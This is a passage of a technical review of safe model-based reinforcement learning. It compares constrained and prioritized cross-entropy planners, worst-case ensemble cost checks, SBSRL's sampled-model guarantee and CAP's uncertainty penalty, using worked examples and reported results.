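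A reviewer of *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* asked why Wen and Topcu had not used a Lagrange multiplier. The existing analysis of plain CEM would then apply directly. But this version would rank candidates by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which can select unsafe candidates as elites even when enough safe ones are available.

### The experiments with policies

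Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot with short-range sensors, a goal region and a forbidden region. The policy network had two hidden layers of 30 units, and each trajectory lasted 30 steps. They used the constraint to specify the task. In one experiment, a trajectory had a cost of −1 if it reached the goal and 0 otherwise. The limit was −0.5, so a feasible policy had to reach the goal at least half the time. In another, the cost was −1 only if the robot reached the goal and never entered the forbidden region. A cost of this kind depends on the whole trajectory and can't be split into costs for each step.

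The experiments tested four combinations of objective and constraint, with five runs of each starting from infeasible policies. The constrained cross-entropy search found feasible policies for all four combinations. CPO, a model-free method, either needed far more samples to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, and it did worst when the cost depended on the whole trajectory. When both methods started from a feasible policy, both left the feasible region early in training, but the cross-entropy search returned sooner.

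Wen and Topcu also trained TRPO with a fixed penalty of 100 times the cost. The resulting policies either violated the constraint or stayed far within its limit, and those that satisfied it had a lower objective than the policy constrained CEM found.

All these experiments use one small navigation problem, and two of the reviewers criticized this. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient-based ones, especially in large problems, because it learns nothing about policies it has not tried. However, it can evaluate all the candidates in a round in parallel.

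### From policies to plans

Liu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to action sequences inside a learned model. This removes much of the sampling problem because a plan has only 16 numbers, while a policy network with two layers of 30 units has 900 weights between those layers alone. But the planner has to repeat the search at every step. Liu and colleagues also replaced the expected cost with the worst cost that any network in the ensemble predicts.

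A single round shows why the selection rule matters. Suppose a plan is one number, actions above 0.7 are unsafe, and the planner keeps two of six candidates as elites.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Reward − 3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A planner that subtracts three times the cost from the reward keeps the actions 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.75, which is unsafe, and their standard deviation is 0.15, so about 63% of the candidates in the next round will be unsafe. A planner that selects feasible candidates first and then ranks them by reward keeps 0.6 and 0.4. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 2% of its next candidates will be unsafe. This choice is cautious, since an action of 0.7 would still be safe and earn more, but later rounds can move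 up towards the boundary.

A penalty above 5 per unit of cost would fix this particular round, because the penalized score would then also select 0.6 and 0.4. But this threshold scales with the rewards, so doubling them would raise it to 10. If only one of the six candidates were safe, no penalty would help, because a planner that always keeps two elites would have to keep an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues explain the drift towards danger in the same way. Near a hazard most candidates are unsafe, so most elites are too, and they pull the next distribution further towards the hazard.

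Their experiments support this explanation. They compared feasible-first CEM with two planners that subtracted a large penalty for predicted violations, one using CEM and the other random search. All three planners used the same learned models. Random search drew 5,000 candidates at once and never refitted its distribution. The table shows the number of unsafe steps in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three seeds.

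| Task | Feasible-first CEM | Penalized CEM | Penalized random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Feasible-first selection reduced violations by a factor of 3 to 15 and slightly lowered the reward. On three of the four tasks, penalized CEM had more violations than random search, so refitting did not make the penalized search safer.

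The comparison doesn't fully isolate the selection rule, because the planners also discounted future costs differently. Penalized CEM multiplied both reward and cost by 0.98 for each further step, while feasible-first CEM used 0.98 for reward and 0.4 for cost. The 0.4 factor doesn't affect which plans count as feasible, since those have no predicted cost, but it matters when every plan is unsafe and the planner ranks them by cost. A violation at the next step then counts 1, while violations at all later steps together count less than 0.67. The planner therefore prefers plans that postpone their first violation the longest, which gives the robot time to observe more and plan again.

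### Too few feasible plans

Published variants differ in how they choose elites when some candidates are feasible, but too few to fill the elite set. Wen and Topcu fill the remaining places with the lowest-cost infeasible candidates, and Ma and colleagues do the same in CAP, which penalizes model error. Liu and colleagues use only the feasible candidates unless there are none, in which case they use the lowest-cost candidates.

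Suppose the round above had produced only the actions 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Filling up adds 0.9 or 0.8, which have the same cost. If it adds 0.8, the new mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so half of the next candidates will be unsafe, but the search continues. Refitting to the single feasible candidate instead gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0. Every later candidate would be identical, and the stopping rule of Liu and colleagues ends the search at once.

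Ending the search there is harmless if the model is right about that plan. But when only one plan among 500 looks feasible, it may look that way because of a prediction error, and this variant would still select it. Taking the worst prediction of the ensemble makes such a mistake less likely but can't rule it out. Filling up the elite set keeps the search wide enough to test other plans, but it also samples more unsafe ones inside the model. A third option is to add noise to the variance after each refit, as Szita and Lörincz did when they used CEM to learn Tetris.

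### Which plan to carry out

Ma and colleagues' method returns the mean of the final distribution, as plain CEM does. The mean can be unsafe even if every elite is safe. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, a steering angle of −1 passes it on the left, and +1 passes it on the right. If half the elites turn left and half turn right, their mean is 0, and the robot drives into the obstacle. With more rounds the distribution usually settles on one side, but a planner with a small, fixed number of rounds may stop before then.

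Liu and colleagues instead return the elite with the highest reward. This avoids the collision in the example because the model has evaluated that plan. However, the highest-scoring sample is also the one whose score is most likely to be inflated by model error, and it contains random jitter that a mean would smooth out. If no candidate is feasible, the elites are the 12 plans with the lowest cost, but the algorithm as printed still returns the one with the highest reward rather than the least dangerous one.

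A planner could avoid most of these problems by evaluating the mean as one more candidate. It would execute the mean if the model predicts that it is feasible, and otherwise the best feasible sample. If no candidate is feasible, it would execute the one with the lowest cost.

### When constraints conflict

Feasible-first selection treats all constraints as a single requirement. If a robot has to stay in its lane and an obstacle blocks the lane, every plan that reaches the goal breaks a constraint. The planner will keep the robot where it is, although its designer might prefer it to leave the lane for a moment. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, propose a variant called TierCEM that follows a fixed order of priority. In each round it selects the elites as follows:

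1. Keep the candidates that satisfy the most important constraint.
2. Among these, keep the ones that satisfy the next constraint, and continue down the list.
3. If a constraint eliminates all the remaining candidates, restore the set from before that constraint. The elites are the candidates in this set that violate the constraint least. Ignore all constraints further down.
4. If some candidates satisfy every constraint, the elites are those that satisfy the last one by the widest margin.

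A candidate that fails an important constraint can't make up for it by doing well on a less important one. Progress towards the goal can also be a constraint, ranked among the others. After the last round, TierCEM returns the best elite rather than the mean.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues first tested TierCEM in two dimensions, with a round obstacle on the lane between the start and the goal. The model was exact, and the robot could stop at any time. They ranked progress first and tried both orders for the other two constraints, staying in the lane and avoiding the obstacle, with 20 runs each. TierCEM reached the goal in all 20 runs of each order and broke only the lower-priority constraint. Constrained CEM broke neither constraint but never reached the goal. CEM with equal weights for both constraints always reached the goal, but it hit the obstacle in all 20 runs where avoiding the obstacle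 ranked above staying in the lane.

TierCEM's advantage over constrained CEM comes from ranking progress first. When Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ranked it last, TierCEM also stalled in every run. The comparison is therefore partly between two specifications. Stalling is the correct result if neither constraint may ever be broken, and Roldan Sanchez and colleagues agree that constrained CEM does what its objective specifies.

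Weighted CEM did as well as TierCEM once its weights were tuned. With a ratio of 25 to 1 in favour of the more important constraint, it also reached the goal in every run and broke only the less important one. With the lane ranked first, it needed 16 steps instead of 32. However, the right weights are hard to find. With the lane first, the planner left it in none of the 20 runs at 25 to 1, in 6 at 5 to 1, and in 15 at 2.5 to 1. With the obstacle first, a ratio of only 1.4 to 1 was enough.

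TierCEM doesn't need these weights, but it still needs tuning. The results above use an initial variance of 1.00. At 0.75, TierCEM reached the goal in 2 of 5 runs when the obstacle had priority over the lane, and in none of 5 when the lane had priority. When it carried out all 8 planned actions before replanning, instead of 4, it reached the goal every time but hit the higher-priority obstacle in 4 of 5 runs.

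A priority order also can't enforce a constraint that the robot is physically unable to satisfy. In another test, the robot had momentum and started 1.6 units from the obstacle, and avoiding the obstacle ranked above staying in the lane. At a speed of 1.4, the robot needed 0.82 units to stop, and it left the lane to avoid the obstacle. At a speed of 2.0, it needed 1.67 units to stop, and it hit the obstacle.

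### TierCEM with contact and a learned model

The harder test was Push-T, where a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The tool had to avoid an obstacle and stay in a lane that the obstacle blocked. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested both the exact simulator and DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained vision network extracts from images. With DINO-WM, a small network used these features to estimate the probability of violating each constraint, and another estimated the distance to the target. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The error is the block's final distance from the target in pixels, and the violations are percentages of time steps.

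| Planner | Error, exact | Obstacle, exact | Lane, exact | Error, learned | Obstacle, learned | Lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, obstacle first | 20.6 | 0.5% | 64.8% | 58.0 | 10.4% | 66.4% |
| TierCEM, lane first | 22.3 | 44.0% | 10.3% | 45.3 | 54.3% | 3.2% |
| Weighted CEM, obstacle first | 15.0 | 1.2% | 71.7% | 46.5 | 12.0% | 79.2% |
| Weighted CEM, lane first | 18.1 | 29.9% | 11.7% | 14.9 | 47.4% | 26.4% |
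| Equal-weight CEM | 17.3 | 19.5% | 15.3% | 21.6 | 34.8% | 19.9% |
| Constrained CEM | 21.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 105.1 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

With the exact simulator, constrained CEM was the best choice. It found a narrow set of plans that satisfied both constraints and moved the block as close to the target as TierCEM did. TierCEM spent an avoidable 65% of the time outside the lane because, once a constraint eliminates all the candidates in a round, it skips the remaining constraints on its list. Weighted CEM with a 25 to 1 weighting satisfied the more important constraint about as well as TierCEM, with a slightly smaller error.

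The ranking changed when the task became harder. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the target further away in two steps, and the error of constrained CEM rose from 21 to 56 and then to 88 pixels. At the same three distances, the error of TierCEM with the obstacle first was 21, 16 and 31 pixels. Constrained CEM also needs many samples to find plans that satisfy every constraint. With 300 candidates per round instead of 1,200, it often failed to complete the task.

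With the learned model, constrained CEM almost never broke a constraint but left the block 105 pixels from the target. TierCEM moved the block closer and still followed its priorities, although the tool now touched the obstacle in 10% of the steps even when avoiding it was the top priority. Weighted CEM had similar results with the same top priority, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. When the lane was the top priority, TierCEM was clearly better at respecting it, with 3% lane violations against 26% for weighted CEM, but its error was three times as large.

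When the two constraints could be satisfied together, the order made almost no difference. In a version of Push-T with an obstacle and an outer boundary, TierCEM broke the two constraints in 9.6% and 20.9% of the steps, and constrained CEM in 8.7% and 20.4%. Their errors were also nearly the same. The best ratio for weighted CEM was 5 to 1 in this version of the task and 25 to 1 in the other, so the best weights did not carry over.

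Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the model in a second two-dimensional task, with five runs per condition. When they added noise to the constraint estimates, or trained the estimator on only half of the area, the robot stopped short of the goal and broke no constraints. When they gave the planner the wrong speed for the robot, it reached the goal but broke constraints in 3 of 5 runs. They conclude that errors in the constraint estimates lead to caution and errors in the dynamics lead to violations. The claim about constraint estimates probably doesn't hold in general, because an estimator that misses a hazard would make the planner less cautious.

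### Training the model through the planner

All these planners use a model fitted beforehand to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Amos and Yarats point out that the most accurate model is not necessarily the best one for control, a problem known as objective mismatch. For example, if a robot records most of its data on open floor, its model can achieve a low average error by predicting movement there precisely, while still making large errors near hazards, where accuracy matters most for planning.

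One solution is to train the model on the results of the planner. This requires the derivative of the chosen plan with respect to the model's parameters, and the selection of elites in CEM has no useful derivative. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the elites unchanged and occasionally replaces one of them abruptly. Amos and Yarats therefore give every candidate a weight between 0 and 1:

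$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_i-\nu)/\tau}},\qquad \sum_i w_i=k .$$

Here $x_i$ is the candidate's score (higher is better), and $\nu$ is the threshold at which the weights add up to $k$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp the selection is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the weights become 1 for the elites and 0 for all others, which is ordinary CEM. In the worked round, with the penalized scores and $\tau=1$, the two elites each get a weight of 0.62, the action 0.8 gets 0.38, and the action 0.1 gets 0.01. The refit uses these weights, so the plan changes smoothly with the model. The gradient trains the model, but the planner still finds actions by sampling, unlike planners that find them with gradients.

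*Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Mottahedi and Pavlak, 2022) extends the differentiable cross-entropy method to constrained problems with a method called MPC-CDCEM. Storing the derivatives for every sampled trajectory takes a lot of memory, so the planner searches over short codes, and a trained decoder network turns each code into a full sequence of actions.

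They describe the selection as feasible-first, but the algorithm they print works differently. It computes one set of soft weights from the rewards and another from the costs, and combines them:

$$w_i=\alpha\,w_i^{\text{reward}}+(1-\alpha)\,w_i^{\text{cost}} .$$

A candidate can keep a large weight because of its reward alone. In the worked round with a sharp selection, the reward weights go to the actions 1.0 and 0.9, both unsafe, and the cost weights go only to actions among 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha=0.5$, half of the weight goes to unsafe plans. The method also returns the mean of its final distribution, so the robot may carry out a plan that was never checked with the model.

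Mottahedi and Pavlak tested the method on the Goal task with Point, using three seeds. Over the first 5,000 iterations it averaged 29.75 violations, against 56.21 for CEM without the constrained selection and 812.4 for CPO. Its reward was slightly lower. The whole method was therefore safer than unconstrained planning, but it is unclear whether training the model through the planner contributed to this, because the test did not include a constrained CEM with a conventionally trained model.

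The role of $\alpha$ is also unclear. By definition, a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to reward, which should increase violations. But Mottahedi and Pavlak report that violations fell sharply as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.4, then fell further at higher values while the reward declined. Their experiments may have used $\alpha$ as the weight on cost.

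## Checking a plan against the worst of several models

Ranking feasible plans first only helps if the planner can identify them. A single learned model will predict that some plans are feasible when they actually end in a hazard, and the search tends to find those plans. Liu and colleagues therefore check every plan with several networks and use the highest predicted cost.

### The robust cross-entropy method

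Each of the $M$ networks starts from the observed state $s_0$ and predicts its own trajectory for the planned actions, $s^m_{t+1}=f_m(s^m_t,a_t)$. The planner then computes one reward and one cost for the plan:

$$\hat r=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} r(s^m_{t+1}),\qquad \hat c=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\beta^t\max_{m}\,c(s^m_{t+1}).$$

The reward is an average over the networks, but the cost at each step is the highest that any network predicts, so a step has a cost of 1 if even one network predicts a hazard.

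Because the maximum is inside the sum, $\hat c$ can exceed the cost that any single network predicts. If four networks each predict one unsafe step, but at different times, $\hat c$ includes four unsafe steps before discounting. The estimate is therefore at least as cautious as one that uses the worst single network for the whole plan.

Liu and colleagues set the cost discount $\beta$ to 0.4, which is steep over their horizon of 8 steps. A violation in the first predicted state has a weight of 1, and one five steps later has a weight of $0.4^5$, about 0.01.

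The effect of this discount depends on the feasibility threshold. The paper requires a cost of 0 at every predicted step and mentions no tolerance, so one unsafe prediction from any network rules a plan out, however little weight the discount gives it. With a tolerance of 0.05, a plan could spend its last four steps inside a hazard and still pass, because those steps add only 0.042 to the cost.

OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains a separate implementation with a different threshold. It takes the highest predicted cost at each step, adds these up without a discount and multiplies the sum by $1{,}000/H$ to estimate the cost of a full episode. A plan is feasible if this estimate is at most the user's cost limit. With a horizon of $H = 8$ and a limit of 25, the summed cost may be up to 0.2. A plan with one clear violation, which has a cost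 of 1, fails because its estimate is 125. However, OmniSafe's dynamics model also predicts the cost, so a plan with a small fractional cost can pass. The library also ranks all candidates by cost whenever too few are feasible to fill the elite set, as Wen and Topcu do. OmniSafe's results may therefore differ from those in the paper.

### What the violation counts show

The robust method is the feasible-first planner. Early in training, it took 3 to 15 times fewer unsafe steps than penalized CEM, for example 16 instead of 184 with the Point robot on level 1. These figures are averages over only three seeds, and the experiments used simplified observations.

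The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the worst-case check. Measuring that would require a third planner that uses the same feasible-first selection but averages the cost over the networks, and Liu and colleagues don't report one. They attribute the difference to the selection rule.

On level 2 with Point, 231 unsafe steps in 10,000 is about 23 per 1,000-step episode, just under the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues set. Yet the planner accepted a plan with a predicted violation only when it had found no plan without one. Some of the unsafe steps probably came early in training, when the networks had little data, and others may have been unavoidable by the time the hazard came within the planning horizon. The rest must be violations that none of the networks predicted.

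When Liu and colleagues lowered the cost limit for the model-free methods CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on the same task, the reward fell sharply. Neither method came close to the planner's reward at a similar rate of violations.

### From a few networks to every plausible model

A stricter check would cover every model that is consistent with the data. With a Gaussian process, this set has an exact definition. After $n$ episodes, the process gives a mean prediction $\mu_n$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for each state coordinate. The set $\mathcal F_n$ contains all functions that stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the mean everywhere, where $\beta_n$ is large enough for the set to contain the true dynamics with high probability. A policy $\pi$ passes the check if

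$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,f)\le C,$$

where $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected total cost of $\pi$ if the world followed $f$. Any policy that passes is safe as long as the set really does contain the true dynamics. But the set is infinite, and the worst function for one policy may be harmless for another, so the planner would have to search the set again for every policy it considers.

Two earlier methods approximate this maximum. LAMBDA (As and colleagues, 2022) uses a Bayesian world model, which keeps a probability distribution over possible models instead of a single fit, to make pessimistic estimates of cost. ActSafe (2025) uses its model's uncertainty to tighten the cost limit. It only explores in its first episodes, then starts to maximize reward. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that both methods replace the exact maximum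 with heuristics, so the original guarantees no longer apply to the algorithm that runs. They also say that LAMBDA ensures safety only once training has converged.

### One constraint for each sampled model

The method of Vignola and colleagues, SBSRL, replaces the infinite set with a finite sample of functions and applies the cost limit to each of them. It chooses a policy for a whole episode of $T$ steps:

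1. Before learning starts, draw $M$ functions from the Gaussian process. Each one is a complete guess at the dynamics.
2. Fit the process to all the data so far, and clip each function wherever it leaves the range $\mu_n\pm\beta_n\sigma_n$.
3. Find the policy $\pi_n$ that solves the problem below.
4. Run $\pi_n$ for one episode, add the data and return to step 2. If the problem has no solution, drop its last constraint, solve it once more and stop.

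The problem in step 3 is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,\mu_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f_n^m)\le C-\Delta_\zeta\;\;\text{for all } m,\qquad J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n)\ge d_n .$$

Here $J_r(\pi,\mu_n)$ is the expected reward under the mean prediction, and $f_n^m$ is the clipped version of function $m$. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ allows for the difference between the sampled functions and reality. The last constraint makes the policy explore by requiring $J_{s_n}$, the sum of the model's epistemic uncertainty along the predicted path, to be at least $d_n$.

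Most earlier methods encourage exploration by maximizing reward plus some multiple of the uncertainty. The multiple is hard to tune, because the agent explores regions irrelevant to the task if it is too large and collects too little data if it is too small. SBSRL instead requires the policy to collect a minimum amount of information, $d_n$. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the constraint changes nothing. If no safe policy can collect that much, the model is already accurate for all safe policies, and learning can stop.

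### The assumptions and the guarantee

The safety guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The noise in each transition is Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma_w^2$ every time and no dependence between steps.
- The designer has a prior prediction of the dynamics, a kernel and a number $B$. In each state coordinate, the difference between the true dynamics and the prior prediction has a norm of at most $B$ in the function space that the kernel defines. This norm is large for functions that take large values or change quickly by the kernel's standards.
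- There is a safe policy to start from. Its expected cost must be below $C$ by some margin $\Delta$ under all the dynamics within a range around the prior prediction, whose width depends on $B$ and the kernel.
- Rewards and costs are known functions with an upper limit, and the optimizer solves the constrained problem exactly.

Vignola and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge. This knowledge can come from recorded data or a simulator, with $B$ covering the mismatch with reality. If the designer sets $B$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

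The proof needs only one good function in the sample. Suppose one of the $M$ functions is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics $f^*$ in each of the $d$ state coordinates, everywhere. Its one-step predictions are then off by at most $\zeta\sqrt d$. If this error is small compared with the noise, the predicted and the true distributions of the next state overlap almost completely. Over $T$ steps, with a cost of at most $c_{\max}$ per step, the expected total costs differ by at most

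$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt d\,\frac{T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

SBSRL lowers the limit by exactly this margin, so if function $m$ is the good one,

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)\le J_c(\pi,f_n^m)+\Delta_\zeta\le C .$$

The policy satisfies the constraint under every function, so the planner doesn't have to identify the accurate one. Clipping a function to a range that contains the true dynamics never moves it further from them, so clipping can't make the accurate function worse.

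The guarantee can fail only if the sample contains no good function or the range misses the true dynamics, and each of these has a probability of at most $\delta$. It therefore holds for all episodes at once with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% if $\delta$ is 0.05. It applies to the expected cost, so single episodes can still exceed the limit.

The safety constraints also can't make the problem infeasible, so only the exploration constraint can end the learning. The starting policy satisfies the safety constraints in every episode if the range contains the true dynamics and $\Delta_\zeta$ is smaller than the starting margin $\Delta$.

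Vignola and colleagues prove that learning ends with a nearly optimal policy under two further assumptions. The prior prediction and the kernel must not change abruptly, and the information that $N$ observations can provide must grow slowly with $N$. The common squared exponential kernel meets both conditions on bounded inputs. The upper bound they prove on the number of episodes before learning ends grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in reward, so halving the shortfall at least quadruples the bound. The actual number of episodes may be much smaller.

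The comparison covers only policies that the agent can reach from the starting policy through a continuous series of policies that are all safe by some margin. For example, a car might start with a policy that passes an obstacle on the left, when passing on the right would be faster. If every policy in between hits the obstacle, SBSRL isn't guaranteed to find the faster route.

### How many models the guarantee needs

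The chance that a random function is close to the true dynamics falls quickly as the number of state coordinates grows. To bound this chance, Vignola and colleagues adapt a result by Prajapat and colleagues. The small-ball exponent $\phi(\zeta)$ describes how likely a function drawn from the Gaussian process is to stay within $\zeta$ of the prior prediction everywhere. In one coordinate, this probability is $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$. The true dynamics may differ from the prior prediction, which costs a further factor of up to $e^{-B^2/2}$, and all $d$ coordinates must match at once. A single draw is therefore good with a probability of at least

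$$p=e^{-d\left(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta)\right)} .$$

All $M$ draws miss with a probability of at most $(1-p)^M$. To keep this below $\delta$, the sample size has to satisfy

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)} .$$

Take $\delta=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\phi(\zeta)=3$. The exponent in $p$ is then $-3.5d$. In two dimensions, $p=e^{-7}\approx0.0009$, and $M$ must be about 3,300. Other dimensions give:

| State dimensions | Functions required |
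|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | 3,284 |
| 4 | 3.6 million |
| 10 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |

Each added dimension multiplies the number by about 33. These figures are also optimistic, because they fix the exponent at 3, when it actually rises as $\zeta$ shrinks. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ grows with the square of the episode length, so $\zeta$ must be tiny. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the state has two dimensions, the cost per step is at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the margin at 5, $\zeta$ must be about 0.000035, nearly 3,000 times smaller than the noise's standard deviation. A random function will hardly ever be that close to the true dynamics everywhere.

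A larger $\zeta$ would reduce the number of functions but also lower the cost limit for every policy. Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case for a very general class of problems, and found that far fewer functions were enough in practice.

### Experiments in simulation and on a race car

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The cost was the pendulum's angular speed in the first task and the cart's distance from the centre in the second. Over five seeds, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every training episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks.

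On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe, which explored for the first three or five episodes without trying to earn reward. When the exploration threshold was too high, no safe policy could meet it, so SBSRL dropped the exploration constraint early and then behaved as if it had none.

These runs did not meet the conditions of the theorem. They used 30 functions, and with the values from the worked example, 30 draws in two dimensions guarantee only a 2.7% chance that one of them is good. The planner was a variant of CEM that subtracted fixed penalties for broken constraints, so a high reward could in principle outweigh a violation.

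The main experiments also used the TS1 scheme instead of sampling complete functions. TS1 draws each transition separately, so the same state and action can lead to different predictions at different times. Vignola and colleagues state that their theory doesn't cover this. When they compared TS1 with two ways of sampling complete functions, all three earned similar rewards. TS1 and the version closest to the theory had no violations. The third method, which redraws the functions after each episode, had small violations on the cart task, where the largest excess in a run averaged 0.025 against a limit of 1.5.

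For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and used learned estimates of reward and cost to search for a policy. They call this version an empirical heuristic to which the theorems do not apply. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Both the measurements and the motors lagged, so the networks also received a short history of states and actions, 45 numbers in all. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres.

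Vignola and colleagues first recorded 25,000 real transitions on the car with a safe but suboptimal policy and trained the networks on them. In 75 further episodes, SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the cost within the limit. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

This is good evidence that a pessimistic estimate can help on real hardware, but it comes from only three runs. Even if all three stayed within the limit throughout, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

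The larger tests, in simulation, covered five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, while MBPO, a similar method with no safety margin, exceeded it on some. However, the 25 runs of each task are not independent, because they started from only five sets of trained networks, all fitted to the same recorded data.

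Vignola and colleagues also varied the number of networks on a task with a pole on a cart. Five were enough to stay within the limit. Larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but earned slightly less reward. One reason for the lower reward is that each added network may reject a safe plan. If each network rejects 5% of safe plans, independently of the others, five networks together reject 23% and thirty reject 79%.

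### When all the models are wrong together

A worst-case check flags a plan as dangerous only if at least one model predicts the danger. Suppose each of five networks misses a certain kind of hazard 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only 0.03% of the time. If they always miss the same hazards, the rate stays at 20%, the same as with one network.

The search also makes partly shared errors more harmful. In one example, 500 plans all have the same true cost, and each of five networks estimates it with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The planner scores each plan by the highest of its five estimates, then picks the plan with the lowest score. The table shows the median amount by which that score falls below the true cost, alongside the same figure for a planner that averages the five estimates.

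| Correlation between the networks' errors | Highest of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Judging a plan by the worst of five networks' estimates is better than averaging them, but it is no better than using one network if all five make the same errors. Even if their errors are independent, the chosen plan looks somewhat safer than it is.

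Networks in an ensemble share many errors because they usually have the same structure and learn from the same data. If a robot has only driven on dry floors, all its networks may predict that it can stop in time on a wet one. In Liu and colleagues' planner, all the networks also depend on the same cost classifier, so checking more trajectories can't reveal a hazard that the classifier misses.

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process spread out as widely as the prior allows where there is no data, but neural networks may agree closely even in a region that none of them has data for. The proof for SBSRL depends on one sampled function being close to the true dynamics everywhere, and Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble of networks doesn't guarantee this.

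Sampling from a Gaussian process can still fail if the prior is wrong. If the kernel assumes smooth motion and the robot hits a wall, the true dynamics may lie outside the set that $B$ describes, and every sampled function may be wrong at impact. Drawing more functions from the same prior wouldn't reliably fix this.

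## Adding model uncertainty to the predicted cost: the conservative penalty and its guarantee

A worst-case check rejects a plan only if at least one of several models predicts the danger. CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, instead estimates how wrong the learned model could be at each step and adds a matching penalty to the predicted cost. If the penalty is always large enough to cover the model's error, a policy whose penalized cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit.

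### From model error to cost error

The argument compares two numbers for the same policy $\pi$: its real expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ and the cost $\hat J_c(\pi)$ that the learned model $\hat T$ predicts. It also needs a measure of how far a predicted transition is from the real one. The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to turn the prediction into the truth. If a wheel slips 30% of the time and the model predicts 20%, the distance is 0.1. For a state $s$ and action $a$ it is

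$$D(s,a)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|\hat T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big| .$$

A perfect prediction has a distance of 0. The distance is 1 if the prediction and reality have no outcome in common.

The central step is a lemma about rewards that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted from earlier work by Luo and colleagues. Imagine that the policy runs in the model for its first $j$ transitions and in the real environment from then on, and let $W_j$ be its expected total cost. $W_0$ is then the real cost, and as $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches the predicted cost. The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition, which is real in one and predicted in the other. Adding up all these differences gives

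$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\,V_c(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\,V_c(s')\Big)\Big].$$

Here $V_c(s')$ is the expected cost of continuing from $s'$ in the real environment. The outer average is over trajectories in the model, which the planner can simulate. But the planner can't compute the difference in the large round brackets, because $T$ and $V_c$ are unknown.

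If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V_c$ lies between 0 and $V_{\max}=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most $V_{\max}D(s,a)$. For example, if a slip leads to a remaining cost of 10 and no slip to a remaining cost of 0, the real expectation is 3 and the predicted one is 2. They differ by 1, which is $10\times0.1$.

Now let $u(s,a)$ be any number that is at least $D(s,a)$. Replacing the difference with its upper bound gives

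$$J_c(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_{\max}\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The planner can compute the right-hand side. If it is at most $C$, the policy is feasible in the real environment.

The total penalty contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice. One comes from $V_{\max}$, because one wrong transition can affect the cost of every later step. The other comes from adding up the errors of all the steps. If $u$ is the same everywhere and costs are at most 1, the total penalty is $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $90u$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $9{,}900u$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

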